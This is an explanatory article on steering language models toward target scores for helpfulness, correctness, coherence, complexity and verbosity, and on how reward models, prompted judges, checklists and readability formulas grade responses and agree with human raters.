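# Checking whether a steered language model reaches its target scores

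## What does it mean to give a language model a target score?

Some methods let a user send a language model a request and a list of scores that the answer should earn. For example, a user might ask for a two-sentence summary of a passage about blue light and attach the list [4, 4, 4, 2, 2]. The numbers are scores for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, each on a scale from 0 to 4. This user wants a summary that is as helpful, correct and coherent as the scale allows, in moderately difficult language and of medium length. Such a list is a target vector, and any way of steering a model towards it is a control method. To check the result, a grader reads the summary and scores it on the same five scales. The grader can be a person or a program, but is usually a second language model.

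The scales come from *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), a dataset that researchers at the chip company NVIDIA built with about 200 annotators. They released some 37,000 responses with ratings on all five attributes. The blue-light task is a worked example in their instructions to annotators. One of the sample summaries has exactly the ratings 4, 4, 4, 2, 2. Another, which mentions liquid crystal displays, gets a 3 for complexity and the same ratings otherwise. A third response merely copies the opening sentence of the passage and gets 4 for coherence and 0 for helpfulness.

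### The five attributes

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a larger effort a year later, kept the same scales with almost the same wording. Every whole score has a written description. Shortened descriptions of the bottom, middle and top of each scale follow.

| Attribute | What it covers | 0 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Overall usefulness | Misses what the user wanted | Partly useful, misses the overall goal | Fully in the spirit of the request |
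| Correctness | Accuracy and completeness | All wrong, or task not attempted | A mix of right and wrong | All right, nothing necessary missing |
| Coherence | Clarity and self-consistency | Incomprehensible | A little unclear or inconsistent | Clear throughout |
| Complexity | Difficulty of the language | Children can follow it | High-school education is enough | Reads like an expert's work |
| Verbosity | Length and detail, given the prompt | As short as possible | Average length | Lengthy, wordy or full of extras |

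Helpfulness, correctness and coherence are scored from bad to good, but complexity and verbosity measure style, and the best score for them depends on the reader and the question. The HelpSteer2 guidelines include a yes-or-no question about whether a paragraph on a pop song contains religious comments. The bare answer "No" gets 4 for helpfulness and 0 for both complexity and verbosity. A full-sentence answer is just as correct but gets 2 for verbosity and one point less for helpfulness.

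Across HelpSteer2 as a whole, helpfulness has a correlation of only 0.06 with verbosity and 0.18 with complexity, where 1 would mean that two scores rise together in a perfect linear relation and 0 that they have no linear relation. Length may still matter, because the correlation with verbosity would also be low if some prompts call for long answers and others for short ones. Helpfulness has a correlation of 0.94 with correctness, so the five scores are far from independent. The data contain hardly any responses from which a model could learn what [4, 0, 4, 2, 2] looks like, and Wang and colleagues list the uneven coverage of score combinations among the limitations of HelpSteer2.

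The definition of complexity is less settled than the table suggests. The main text of the 2023 paper describes it as intellectual depth, meaning how much expertise it takes to write the response, but the annotators' instructions focus on vocabulary and sentence structure. A plain-language explanation of a hard subject could score high under the first definition and low under the second.

### How SteerLM turned scores into inputs

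Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way to align a model with human preferences, trains the model towards a single reward and leaves the user nothing to adjust afterwards. *SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proposes writing the scores into the text that the model learns from.

Dong and colleagues first trained a model to predict attributes such as quality, humour and toxicity. They took human ratings of these attributes from Open Assistant, a crowdsourced collection of conversations, converted them to whole numbers from 0 to 9, and wrote them as a line of text, such as `quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9`. The prediction model learned to read a prompt and a response and produce that line. They then used it to relabel the Open Assistant responses and to label those in a second dataset that had no such ratings. The predicted labels worked better than the annotators' own,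 raising the final model from 98.1% to 102.7% of ChatGPT 3.5's score with GPT-4 as judge. Dong and colleagues attribute this to prediction evening out differences between strict and lenient raters.

The steerable model is trained on text in a different order, with the line of scores after the prompt and before the response. The prediction model learns P(v | x, y), the probability of scores v given a prompt x and a response y, while the steerable model learns P(y | v, x), the probability of a response given the scores and the prompt. Because the training data include poor responses as well as good ones, the steerable model learns what kind of text tends to follow low scores and what kind tends to follow high ones. At inference, the user writes the line of scores. In an optional last round, the steerable model generates responses at the highest quality setting, the prediction model scores them,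 and the steerable model is trained again on these scored responses.

For HelpSteer, Wang and colleagues switched to the 0 to 4 range, dropped the last round because it added little, and replaced the text-writing predictor with a regression model that outputs one number per attribute. NVIDIA's *Model Alignment by SteerLM Method*, a tutorial for programmers, shows a request in this format. It sets all five HelpSteer attributes to 4, alongside four older ones such as humour. For the running example, that part of the request would be `helpfulness:4,correctness:4,coherence:4,complexity:2,verbosity:2`. The 2s come from HelpSteer2, whose responses are about three times as long as those in HelpSteer. With HelpSteer2, asking for 2 on complexity and verbosity gave better answers than asking for 4. The target [4, 4, 4, 2, 2] therefore began as a sensible default, close to what strong models tend to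 write anyway.

Early tests showed that changing the target score moves a model's output in the intended direction. Dong and colleagues gave their model 100 prompts chosen to provoke bad behaviour, at toxicity settings of 0, 3, 6 and 9. The average score from Perspective API, a toxicity classifier, rose from 0.063 to 0.086, 0.096 and 0.104. In the HelpSteer tests, raising the verbosity setting lengthened the average response from 422 to 1,125 characters, while raising the complexity setting increased the reading level only slightly, from grade 8.5 to grade 9.1. Character counts and school grades are different scales from the one the user sets, so none of these tests shows whether a request for a 2 produces a response that a rater would score as a 2.

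A steered model may not reach the scores it is given. In HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues remark that the original SteerLM method "does not explicitly enforce" the requested scores. It trains the model to predict the next word of responses already in the dataset, given their labels. This does not penalise the model if it would write a response of verbosity 3 when asked for 2. Even the optional last round, which scores the model's own responses, only labels each one with the score it received.

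Their remedy, SteerLM 2.0, brings the requested scores into the training signal. It works like this:

1. Turn the grader's number into probabilities. The reward model outputs a decimal for each attribute, which the method rescales to a number r between 0 and 1. It then takes a Beta distribution (a curve over that interval) with parameters α = 24r and β = 24 − α. The area under the curve around each whole score is the probability of that score. An output of 2.0 gives α = β = 12, a curve centred on 2 with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The total of 24 matches the spread of the human ratings.
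2. Define the ideal model. By Bayes' rule, P(y | a, x) is proportional to P(a | x, y) · P(y | x), where a is the list of requested scores. In words, take the responses that an ordinary fine-tuned model would write and weight each by the probability that it has the requested scores.
3. Sample ten responses to each of 20,000 prompts from the original SteerLM model, Q′, with the target in the prompt.
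4. Give each response the weight P(a | x, y) · P(y | x) / Q′(y | a, x), and rescale the ten weights to sum to 1. The division corrects for drawing the samples from Q′ and not from the ideal model.
5. Compare these weights with the new model's own. The new model, Q, starts as a copy of Q′, and its weight for each response is Q(y | a, x) / Q′(y | a, x), again rescaled, so at first every response has 0.1. Training makes a response more likely where the ideal weight is higher than the model's, and less likely where it is lower.
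6. Repeat the procedure once, sampling from the improved model.

Training penalizes responses that miss the target. A response that is more verbose than the target gets a low probability in step 1, so it tends to get a low weight in step 4, and the update makes it less likely. Responses were sampled for only one target, [4, 4, 4, 2, 2], chosen to produce a good general assistant, and the results were judged on general benchmarks. On MT Bench, where GPT-4-Turbo rates answers from 1 to 10, the score rose from 8.17 with the original method to 8.28 after two rounds. None of the benchmarks counts how many responses received the five requested scores, so they don't show how well the penalty works.

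### Prompting and activation steering

The easiest way to give a model a target score is to put it in the prompt. A user or developer describes the scales and states the scores they want, without changing the model's weights. The result then depends on how well the prompt describes the scales. *Precise Attribute Intensity Control in Large Language Models via Targeted Representation Editing* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) includes a prompt used as a baseline. It defines the five attributes but explains the numbers with one general scale, from "completely unsatisfactory" at 0 to "excellent" at 4. This is misleading for verbosity, because the prompt describes a 2 as a fair effort with notable limitations, while the HelpSteer guidelines use a 2 for a response of average length. The prompt also defines complexity as intellectual depth, an interpretation that the annotators' instructions play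 down. A model that followed such a prompt faithfully could still miss the target as human raters understand it.

Activation steering changes a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a common method, which averages the activations over each of two contrasting groups of examples, takes the difference as a steering vector, and adds a multiple of it to the activations while the model writes. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) calls the multiplier the steering coefficient. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) covers a variant that instead rotates the activations to a chosen angle with the vector. Either way, the user sets a quantity in the model's internal units. A coefficient of 2 doesn't inherently correspond to a verbosity score of 2, and the same setting can have different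 effects in different contexts.

How these methods compare depends on the test. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, cite AxBench, a comparison in which steering vectors did poorly beside simple prompting and fine-tuning. Their own approach conditions the model during pretraining, the long first phase in which it learns to predict text. They use a separate channel to specify which of 844 features the coming passage should have, and this steers more strongly than prompting or activation steering on comparable open models. But each feature can only be on, off or unspecified, so it can't be set to a score such as 2 out of 4.

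### Pushing an attribute up and reaching a level

Much work on alignment and steering aims for more of something, or less. Let x be a response, R(x) the grader's score for it, and E the average over the responses a model writes. Reinforcement learning from human feedback then tries to

maximise E[R(x)].

A user with a target wants something else, which Zhang and colleagues put as

minimise E[(R(x) − target)²].

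They first rescale all scores to run from 0 to 1, so that [4, 4, 4, 2, 2] becomes [1, 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5]. For several attributes, they take a weighted sum of the squared errors. Their control method, Pre-Control, adjusts the model's activations as it writes to reduce this sum.

For helpfulness, correctness and coherence, the two objectives favour the same responses, because the target of 4 is the top of the scale. They differ on complexity and verbosity. If the verbosity target is 2 and three responses score 1, 2 and 4, maximising the score ranks the third response first. The squared errors are 1, 0 and 4, so matching the target ranks it last. The objectives also treat spread differently. A model that writes half its responses at verbosity 0 and half at 4 averages exactly 2, yet every response has a squared error of 4. The expected squared error equals the squared gap between the average score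 and the target, plus the variance of the scores, so a small error requires both an average near the target and low variance.

Steering to a target score also requires a more accurate grader than maximising a score does. If a grader rates every response one point too high, the best response is still rated highest, so maximising gives the same result. But when the target is a verbosity of 2, the same error leads to responses whose true verbosity is 1, and the grader scores them as exactly on target. When the target is the top score of 4, steering still moves responses in the right direction, but the grader gives a 4 to responses that should get a 3.

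Many reward models give scores that can't be reliably compared across prompts, which is a worse problem than a constant error. Developers often train these models on pairs of responses, using the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Adding one amount to all the rewards for one prompt, and a different amount for the next, therefore leaves every prediction unchanged. A response with reward 4 on one prompt is then not necessarily better than a response with reward 2 on another, as Wang and colleagues point out in HelpSteer2, and a target such as "verbosity 2" has no fixed meaning. A regression model avoids this by learning to reproduce human ratings from 0 to 4, and its scores are comparable across prompts to the extent that the raters used the scale in the same way. In HelpSteer2, at least three people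 rated each response, and they agreed far less on complexity than on helpfulness. Complexity is also one of the two attributes whose target is in the middle of the scale, where a response can score too high or too low.

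## How does a grader turn a response into a score?

A grader that checks a response against [4, 4, 4, 2, 2] must score each of the five attributes. Researchers train reward models on human ratings, prompt general language models to act as judges, break rubrics into small checks, or use formulas such as a word count. These graders differ in where the meaning of a score comes from. A reward model learns from thousands of rated responses what a 2 for verbosity looks like. A prompted judge relies on a few lines of description and what it learned in training. For a word count, someone has to define how the count converts to the 0 to 4 scale.

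### Attribute reward models

An ordinary language model ends in a layer that turns its internal state into a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). An attribute reward model has a much smaller layer in its place, which outputs one number per attribute. The graders that Wang and colleagues trained for HelpSteer2 score a response in three steps:

1. The model processes the prompt and the response, followed by a token that marks the end of the response.
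2. For each token, the model's last layer produces a vector h, a list of several thousand numbers. The grader keeps only the vector for the end-of-response token. In this type of model, a token's vector depends on that token and the ones before it, so the last vector can reflect the whole response.
3. For each attribute k, the new layer has a list of weights w_k, as long as h. It multiplies the matching entries and adds up the products, which gives the score s_k = w_k · h.

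Training reduces the squared error (s_k − r_k)², where r_k is the human rating. If people gave a response 2 for verbosity and the model outputs 2.6, the squared error is 0.36. Wang and colleagues trained the model on about 20,000 rated responses, using each one twice, and kept the version with the lowest error on responses they had left out of training.

A grader trained with squared error learns to output the average rating, because that guess has the smallest expected squared error. Suppose that half the responses of a certain kind have a rating of 1 and the other half a rating of 3. The best output for all of them is 2, which nobody gave. A 2 from such a grader can mean "average length" or "probably 1 or 3". One reward model trained on HelpSteer2, URM, addresses this by outputting the parameters of a normal distribution for each attribute. According to its page on Hugging Face, a site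 for sharing models, scores with low uncertainty are more reliable.

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built ArmoRM, a grader that takes much less compute to train. It starts from an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned to rank responses by human preference. They left that model unchanged, saved its last-token vectors and fitted only the linear layer, using ordinary linear regression on a CPU. The layer has 19 outputs, learned from eight datasets. Each response has ratings only for its own dataset's attributes, so training skips the missing ones. Attributes with similar names stay separate because human annotators rated HelpSteer, while GPT-4 rated another of the datasets with a different rubric.

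ArmoRM also combines its outputs into a single score for ranking responses, using weights that depend on the prompt and correcting for verbosity. On RewardBench, which tests whether a grader scores the better of two responses higher, this combined score reached 89.0, close to the 89.3 of a reward model more than 40 times as large. The result doesn't show whether an output of 2 for verbosity corresponds to a human rating of 2. A user needs the five separate HelpSteer outputs to check a target.

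These outputs are decimals on a different scale because Wang, Xiong and colleagues rescaled all ratings to between 0 and 1 before training. According to ArmoRM's model card on Hugging Face, multiplying an output by 5 and subtracting 0.5 converts it back to the 0 to 4 scale. The card includes this conversion for one response from HelpSteer, and rounding the results to the nearest whole number gives the second row below.

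| | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM's output | 2.78 | 2.86 | 3.48 | 1.38 | 1.30 |
| Rounded | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Human rating | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The outputs are off by only 0.44 points on average, but after rounding, three of the five scores are wrong. Coherence falls just 0.02 short of rounding to 4. This example shows how much a hit rate can depend on the conversion, though one example can't show how accurate ArmoRM is. A linear layer also has no limits on its output, so it can produce values like 4.3 or −0.2, which a careful user will clip to the ends of the scale.

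ArmoRM was trained on the first HelpSteer dataset, in which one person rated each response and the average verbosity was 1.53. In HelpSteer2, where the target [4, 4, 4, 2, 2] comes from, the average verbosity was 2.00. A verbosity score of 2 from ArmoRM may therefore represent a different level of verbosity than the 2 in the target.

Attribute reward models are well suited to scoring complexity and verbosity, whose middle scores are easier to show by example than to define. It is less clear that they can detect incoherent text, which strong steering can produce. The average coherence in HelpSteer2 is 3.64 out of 4, so a model trained on it has few incoherent responses to learn from. Most of the effort comes before the grader is used. HelpSteer2 used about 1,000 annotators, with 3.4 ratings per response on average, and its makers threw out about half of all the ratings. Once trained, the grader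 produces all five scores in a single pass, without writing any text. But it can't score a new attribute, such as politeness, until someone collects ratings for it.

### Prompted judges

A prompted judge needs no training on ratings. Its prompt usually contains a definition of the attribute, a scale with descriptions of some of its scores (known as anchors), the response, and an instruction to answer with a number.

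Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, give the full text of a judge prompt for the five HelpSteer2 attributes. They needed a judge because they were training models to predict the scores that their own answers would receive, and they used GPT-5.4. The prompt has these parts:

- **Definitions.** Each attribute gets one line. Verbosity, for example, is the amount of detail relative to what the user asked for. Complexity is the intellectual depth needed to write the response, which is again not the definition in the annotators' instructions.
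- **Scale.** The judge gives each attribute a whole number from 0 to 9. The prompt has no description of what a 3 or a 7 means.
- **Guidance.** Higher is not always better for complexity and verbosity, missing facts lower correctness even if nothing in the response is false, and in a long conversation only the final answer counts.
- **Reference responses.** Where they exist, the prompt includes other responses to the same request with their human scores. These take over the role of anchors, but they are available only for requests that people have already graded.
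- **Output.** The judge returns five labelled numbers in JSON, a structured text format, and nothing else.

According to the prompt, the 0 to 9 scale comes from doubling the human ratings from 0 to 4, but doubling 4 gives 8, so no human rating corresponds to a 9. The running example is [8, 8, 8, 4, 4] on this scale. In one example from the paper, the judge still gives a 9 for both correctness and coherence to a short, accurate answer about a rifle. Halving a 9 gives 4.5, which is off the original scale. Multiplying by 4/9 instead turns a 9 into a 4, but it also turns an 8 into 3.6 and a 7 into 3.1. A 7 is then clearly a 3, whereas halving puts it on the border between 3 and 4.

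Separate scores show which attributes are off target, which a single overall grade would hide. For example, another answer to the same question confidently describes the rifle as the wrong type. The judge gives it [2, 1, 8, 4, 4], which is halved to [1, 0.5, 4, 2, 2]. The answer is on target for coherence, complexity and verbosity, but far off for helpfulness and correctness.

Papers on steering often use a different prompt, which covers only coherence. It comes from Betley and colleagues (2025), who studied how fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can make it misbehave in general. *Beyond Linear Steering* (Oozeer, Marks and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to check that steered text still made sense, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The prompt asks for a score from 0 to 100 and defines three points on that scale: 0 is text that is not even valid English, 50 is a rambling answer that kind of makes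 sense, and 100 is an answer with no signs of confusion. The judge must ignore factual errors and reply with a single number. The prompt doesn't define the other 98 scores, so the judge has to decide how a 70 differs from an 80.

Small edits to this prompt can change what it measures. A fuller version in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) includes the question the model was answering and requires an answer to show a clear understanding of it to score 100. Oozeer and colleagues' version leaves the question out, yet still has the judge rate coherence "in the context of the question". Their judge can detect broken sentences but is unlikely to detect a fluent answer to a different question. In the fuller version, the description of 100 rules out hallucinations, but a note at the end allows a completely incorrect answer to score 100, so a judge could follow either one when a response contains an invented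 fact.

Neither version matches the HelpSteer scale for coherence, which covers clarity and self-consistency. Dividing a score of 75 by 25 gives a 3, but the grader did not use HelpSteer's description of a 3 to produce that score.

Prompted judges suit attributes that a user can define in a short text, including new ones for which no ratings exist. They also suit helpfulness and correctness when the judge has enough knowledge of the subject. Each response takes one call to a large model, or five if the user asks about each attribute separately. Oozeer and colleagues' search for a steering strength has 12 steps with 20 responses each, so it needs 240 calls for a single combination of target styles.

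### Using the judge's probabilities

When a judge is about to write its score, it has a probability for every token that could come next. The simplest method takes the number that it actually writes, which at temperature 0 (the setting without random choice) is the most likely one. Another method uses the other candidates as well, by averaging the possible scores with their probabilities as weights:

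score = Σ s · p(s) / Σ p(s),

where s runs over the possible scores and p(s) is the probability of the token for s.

Suppose a judge gives probability 0.2 to a score of 60, 0.5 to 70 and 0.3 to 80. The most likely number is 70, and the weighted mean is 0.2 × 60 + 0.5 × 70 + 0.3 × 80 = 71. If the probabilities of 60 and 80 were swapped for another response, the most likely number would still be 70, but the mean would be 69. The weighted mean can therefore show small differences that are lost when the judge writes a single number.

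The division matters when some of the probability falls on tokens that are not scores, such as the first word of a refusal. If such tokens get a tenth of the probability, the three probabilities above might shrink to 0.18, 0.45 and 0.27. Their weighted sum is then 63.9, and dividing it by their total of 0.9 gives 71 again.

Weighting scores by their probability goes back to G-Eval, a method for grading summaries and dialogue that Liu and colleagues published in 2023. They found that a model asked for a whole number from 1 to 5 often gives the same score to texts of different quality, and that weighting the possible scores by probability broke these ties. GPT-4's token probabilities were not available at the time, so Liu and colleagues drew 20 answers and estimated each score's probability from how often it appeared.

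Steering papers now use the probabilities directly. Oozeer and colleagues take the 20 most likely tokens, the most that OpenAI's interface returns, and compute a weighted average of the whole numbers among them. They describe this as averaging logits, the raw values from which a model computes its probabilities. *Position* (2026), a critique of misalignment research that uses the same method, describes the weights as probabilities, as the formula requires. For yes-or-no questions, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) has the judge answer 1 or 0 and compares the log probabilities of the two digits.

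Zhang, Shan and colleagues provide some evidence that the less likely candidates carry information. They looked at how a small, untrained model ranked the ten possible digits when predicting GPT-5.4's score for its own answer. GPT-5.4's actual score was among the model's five most likely digits 77% of the time, against 50% for five digits picked at random. The 50% baseline is a little low, since always picking the five most common scores would probably also beat it.

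The weighted mean has drawbacks for checking targets. For example, a judge scoring verbosity from 0 to 4 might give probability 0.45 to 2, 0.15 to 3 and 0.40 to 4. If the target is 2, the most likely score is on target, but the mean is 2.95, which rounds to 3, the least likely of the three. A judge that splits its probability equally between 0 and 4 produces a mean of exactly 2, so the response counts as on target even though the judge gave 2 no probability. At the top of the scale, the mean reaches 4 only if the judge puts all its probability there. A response with probability 0.8 on 4 and 0.2 on 3 gets 3.8, so it appears to fall short of a target of 4 that it most likely meets.

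The calculation is simple only if each score is a single token. The digits 0 to 9 are single tokens in practically every model, but some models split 70 into a 7 and a 0. If the judge writes an explanation before its score, the probabilities depend on that explanation. After an explanation that supports a 3, the judge will put nearly all the probability on 3, even if a second attempt would have produced an explanation that supports a 2.

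If the interface returns probabilities, the weighted mean needs no extra calls. Estimating the probabilities by repeated sampling, as in G-Eval, needs one call per sample. Not all papers use the weighted mean, and Oozeer and colleagues use it for only some of their measurements. To measure how strongly a target style is present, they take the number from 0 to 10 that the judge writes.

### Checklists and quoted evidence

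When a judge gives a response 3 for correctness, the score doesn't show which fact the response got wrong, so some graders split the rubric into smaller questions. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, distinguish three levels of detail. With a holistic rubric, the judge gives one overall judgement. With an analytic rubric, it scores each dimension, and with an atomic rubric, it answers yes or no to each of many minimal statements. They class G-Eval as analytic, and the HelpSteer scales also belong in that group. For the request for a two-sentence summary on blue light, one atomic statement would be "The response has exactly two sentences."

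Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, present a method called RULERS that combines a checklist with quotations. It allows partial credit, so its checks are not strictly yes-or-no. The method works as follows:

1. A language model turns the written rubric into a list of checks and rules for what counts as evidence. The program then locks this list and uses it unchanged for every response, so that the judge doesn't reinterpret the rubric each time.
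2. The program splits the response into numbered units, such as sentences.
3. The judge marks each check 0 for absent, 1 for partly present or 2 for clearly present, and cites evidence from the response.
4. The program tests whether the evidence follows the rules, for example whether a quotation really occurs in the response.
5. For each trait (RULERS' term for an attribute), the program adds up the marks, divides by the highest possible total, and maps the result onto the trait's scale, rounding to a whole score.
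6. A statistical model fitted to 200 human-scored examples converts the trait scores into a final score on the human scale.

In step 5, for example, a trait with five checks marked 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0 gets 6 out of 10, or 0.6. On a scale from 0 to 4 this is 2.4, which rounds to 2. All checks count equally, so a response can make up for a serious error by passing two trivial checks, unless whoever writes the checklist prevents it.

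The program can catch a judge that invents a quotation, but it can't check whether a genuine quotation supports the mark, which remains the judge's opinion. Similarly, locking the list of checks keeps them the same for every response but doesn't fix any that are vague or faulty.

An example from *AutoSCORE*, by Wang, Ding and colleagues, shows how a written record helps explain a score. In their method, one model extracts the relevant parts of a response and a second model assigns the score. A student has to draw a conclusion from an experiment on stretching plastics and suggest two improvements. The student gives a conclusion, then proposes stating what kind of plastic each sample was and how much weight hung on each clamp. The extracted record marks the conclusion as valid but lists only the improvement about weight. The rubric gives 3 points for a conclusion with two improvements and 2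 points for a conclusion with one, so the student gets a 2. A teacher might well have accepted both suggestions. If an ordinary judge had given only the 2, nobody could tell why the student lost a point, but here the record shows which suggestion the first model left out.

Checklists work best for correctness and for the parts of helpfulness that consist of meeting stated requirements. They work poorly for coherence, because a grader can quote a contradiction but can't quote anything to show that a response has none. Hong and colleagues list better evidence for holistic or implicit qualities as future work. Checklists also work poorly for verbosity, because a grader can't identify "average length for this request" by adding up features that are present or absent. RULERS has been tried on essays, summaries and short texts written from data, but not on the HelpSteer attributes.

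RULERS uses more tokens than a prompted judge that answers with one number, because it has to write out marks and evidence, but fewer than a prompted judge that makes a separate call for each trait. It also needs a new checklist and new human-scored examples for every task. AutoSCORE needs two calls per response.

### Word counts and reading grades

Some properties of a text need no judge at all. A program can count characters, words or sentences at almost no cost and gets the same result every time. For complexity, the usual measure is a reading-grade formula. The best known is the Flesch-Kincaid grade, which estimates the US school year needed to follow a text:

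grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59.

A response with 100 words, 5 sentences and 150 syllables gets 7.8 + 17.7 − 15.59 = 9.9, or roughly a tenth-grade level. The formula measures sentence length and word length. It matches fairly well the definition of complexity in the HelpSteer annotators' instructions, but has little to do with intellectual depth.

Length is an even less direct measure of verbosity, because the HelpSteer scale is relative to the request. Forty words are a lot for a yes-or-no question but very few for a travel plan. In Wang and colleagues' data, HelpSteer2 responses are on average three times as long as those in HelpSteer, but their average verbosity score is less than half a point higher, which suggests that length and verbosity are only loosely linked. The prompts and annotators also changed between the two datasets, so these figures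 can't be used to convert character counts to scores. A researcher would have to fit that conversion to human ratings, preferably for one type of request at a time.

Rule-based measures are still useful alongside the other graders because they can show whether a control method changed length or sentence structure, and in which direction. If a reward model's verbosity score falls from 3 to 2 while the average word count stays the same, someone should read the responses before counting them as hits. No comparable formula exists for helpfulness, correctness or coherence.

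## How closely do graders agree with people, and people with one another?

If one person gives a summary a 2 for verbosity and another gives it a 3, no grader can match both, and whether the summary reached its target depends on which of them the user asks. Researchers also use human ratings to train and test graders, so people's agreement with one another is the benchmark for a grader's agreement with people.

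### How well the HelpSteer2 raters agreed

Three people scored each response in HelpSteer2. Each person rated the two responses to a prompt one after the other, which made it easier to keep the scores consistent. If the helpfulness scores for a response were more than two points apart, two more people rated it. Wang and colleagues then kept the three ratings closest together.

They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which compares the disagreement between two raters with the disagreement that chance would produce:

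κ = 1 − D_observed / D_chance.

D_observed is the average squared difference between the two raters' scores for the same response. D_chance is the average squared difference when every score from the first rater is paired with every score from the second. Identical ratings give a kappa of 1, and ratings that agree no better than chance give 0. Because the differences are squared, a disagreement between 0 and 4 counts sixteen times as much as one between 0 and 1.

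Suppose one rater gives four responses the scores 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another gives them 1, 3, 3 and 4. They differ by one point on one response, so D_observed is 1/4 = 0.25. The 16 possible pairs of scores have an average squared difference of 2.5. Kappa is 1 − 0.25/2.5 = 0.9.

Wang and colleagues report kappa for each attribute at three stages of the project:

| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
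|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial collection | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
| After improvements | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
| After the final filter | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

The first rise in agreement has several causes. Wang and colleagues and the company that supplied the annotators clarified the guidelines for edge cases, such as whether coherence covers earlier turns of a conversation. At least two people reviewed every annotation. But the company also removed annotators who often disagreed with the others, and keeping the three closest ratings out of five raises agreement even if the raters haven't improved.

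The last rise is partly a result of the filtering itself. The final filter removed prompts if the helpfulness ratings for either response were more than two points apart, which removed about 10% of the samples. A filter like this raises kappa even when the ratings are meaningless. If two people picked scores from 0 to 4 at random, their kappa would be 0, but dropping every case where they were more than two points apart would raise it to 0.5. The HelpSteer2 figures fit this explanation, since kappa rose by about 0.08 for helpfulness and correctness but only by about 0.01 for complexity and verbosity, which the filter did not use.

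Someone who hires people to check steered responses can't use such a filter, because it would remove the hardest cases from the hit rate. The middle row is a better guide to what to expect, though even that comes from a project that discarded many ratings.

### Why coherence has such a low kappa

Most coherence scores in HelpSteer2 are at or near the top of the scale. When nearly all scores are alike, two raters would often agree by chance, so even small disagreements lower kappa. Suppose two raters again differ by one point on one response out of four, but their scores are 4, 4, 3, 4 and 4, 4, 3, 3. D_observed is still 0.25, but D_chance is only 0.5, so kappa falls from 0.9 to 0.5.

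We can roughly estimate from the published figures how many points apart the raters were. If two raters have the same average and the same standard deviation σ, then D_chance is 2σ² and D_observed is 2σ²(1 − κ).

| Attribute | Mean score | Standard deviation | Final kappa | Estimated average squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 2.87 | 1.27 | 0.791 | 0.67 |
| Correctness | 2.96 | 1.27 | 0.793 | 0.67 |
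| Coherence | 3.64 | 0.65 | 0.428 | 0.48 |
| Complexity | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.427 | 0.56 |
| Verbosity | 2.00 | 0.76 | 0.548 | 0.52 |

By this estimate, the raters disagreed no more about coherence than about helpfulness. Their kappa for coherence is lower because the responses differ so little in coherence. (If the published standard deviations describe averages over several raters, single ratings vary more, and the five estimates would be higher and closer together.) Steered text can be much less coherent than anything in HelpSteer2, so kappa for coherence could well be higher on steered responses.

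For a user with a target score, the differences in points matter more than kappa. For example, the average squared difference for verbosity would be 0.52 if two raters gave the same score to 60% of responses, scores one point apart to 36%, and scores two points apart to 4%. In that case, when one person gives a response a 2 for verbosity, a second person will often give it a 1 or 3.

### Helpfulness and correctness are almost one attribute

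Helpfulness and correctness scores have a correlation of 0.943 in HelpSteer2, up from 0.853 in the first HelpSteer dataset. Wang and colleagues say the correlation rose because better models wrote the responses. Since nearly all the responses are coherent, how helpful one is depends mostly on whether it gets the facts right. A rater's general impression of a response may also influence both scores.

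Given this correlation and the standard deviations above, a response's scores on the two attributes typically differ by about 0.4 points. Two people scoring the same response for helpfulness typically differ by about 0.8 points. The scores on the two attributes therefore differ less than people's scores on either one.

A response that reaches 4 for helpfulness will nearly always have a high score for correctness too. This makes little difference to steering toward the target [4, 4, 4, 2, 2], because both scores should be 4, but it means that reaching both scores is not two independent pieces of evidence of control. To show that a method can set the two scores separately, a researcher would need targets where they differ, such as helpfulness 4 and correctness 2, and a grader tested on such responses, which are rare in HelpSteer2.

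### Correlation, average error and absolute agreement

Studies of graders use several measures of agreement, and some are unaffected by errors that determine whether a response is judged to hit its target. For example, if people score four responses 0, 1, 2 and 3, a grader that always adds one point scores them 1, 2, 3 and 4.

**Correlation** measures how close two sets of scores are to a linear relation. Pearson's version is

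r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²),

where x and y are the two scores for a response, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. The grader's scores rise in step with the human ones, so r is 1. Spearman's version applies the same formula to ranks and is also 1. Neither changes when a grader adds a constant.

**Mean absolute error** is the average distance between the grader's score and the human score, ignoring the sign. Here it is 1 point.

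**The intraclass correlation** is the share of the variation in the scores that comes from real differences between responses. The form for absolute agreement is

ICC = V_responses / (V_responses + V_graders + V_rest),

where V_graders is the variance that arises because some graders are stricter than others, and V_rest is the remaining disagreement. In the example, the three variances are 1.67, 0.5 and 0, so the result is 1.67/2.17 = 0.77. Another form, for consistency, leaves out V_graders and gives 1.

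| Measure | Grader that always adds one point |
|---|---|
| Pearson and Spearman correlation | 1 |
| Intraclass correlation, consistency | 1 |
| Intraclass correlation, absolute agreement | 0.77 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.71 |
| Mean absolute error | 1 point |
| Exact matches | 0 of 4 |

This grader ranks responses perfectly but never gives the right score, although subtracting a point would fix it.

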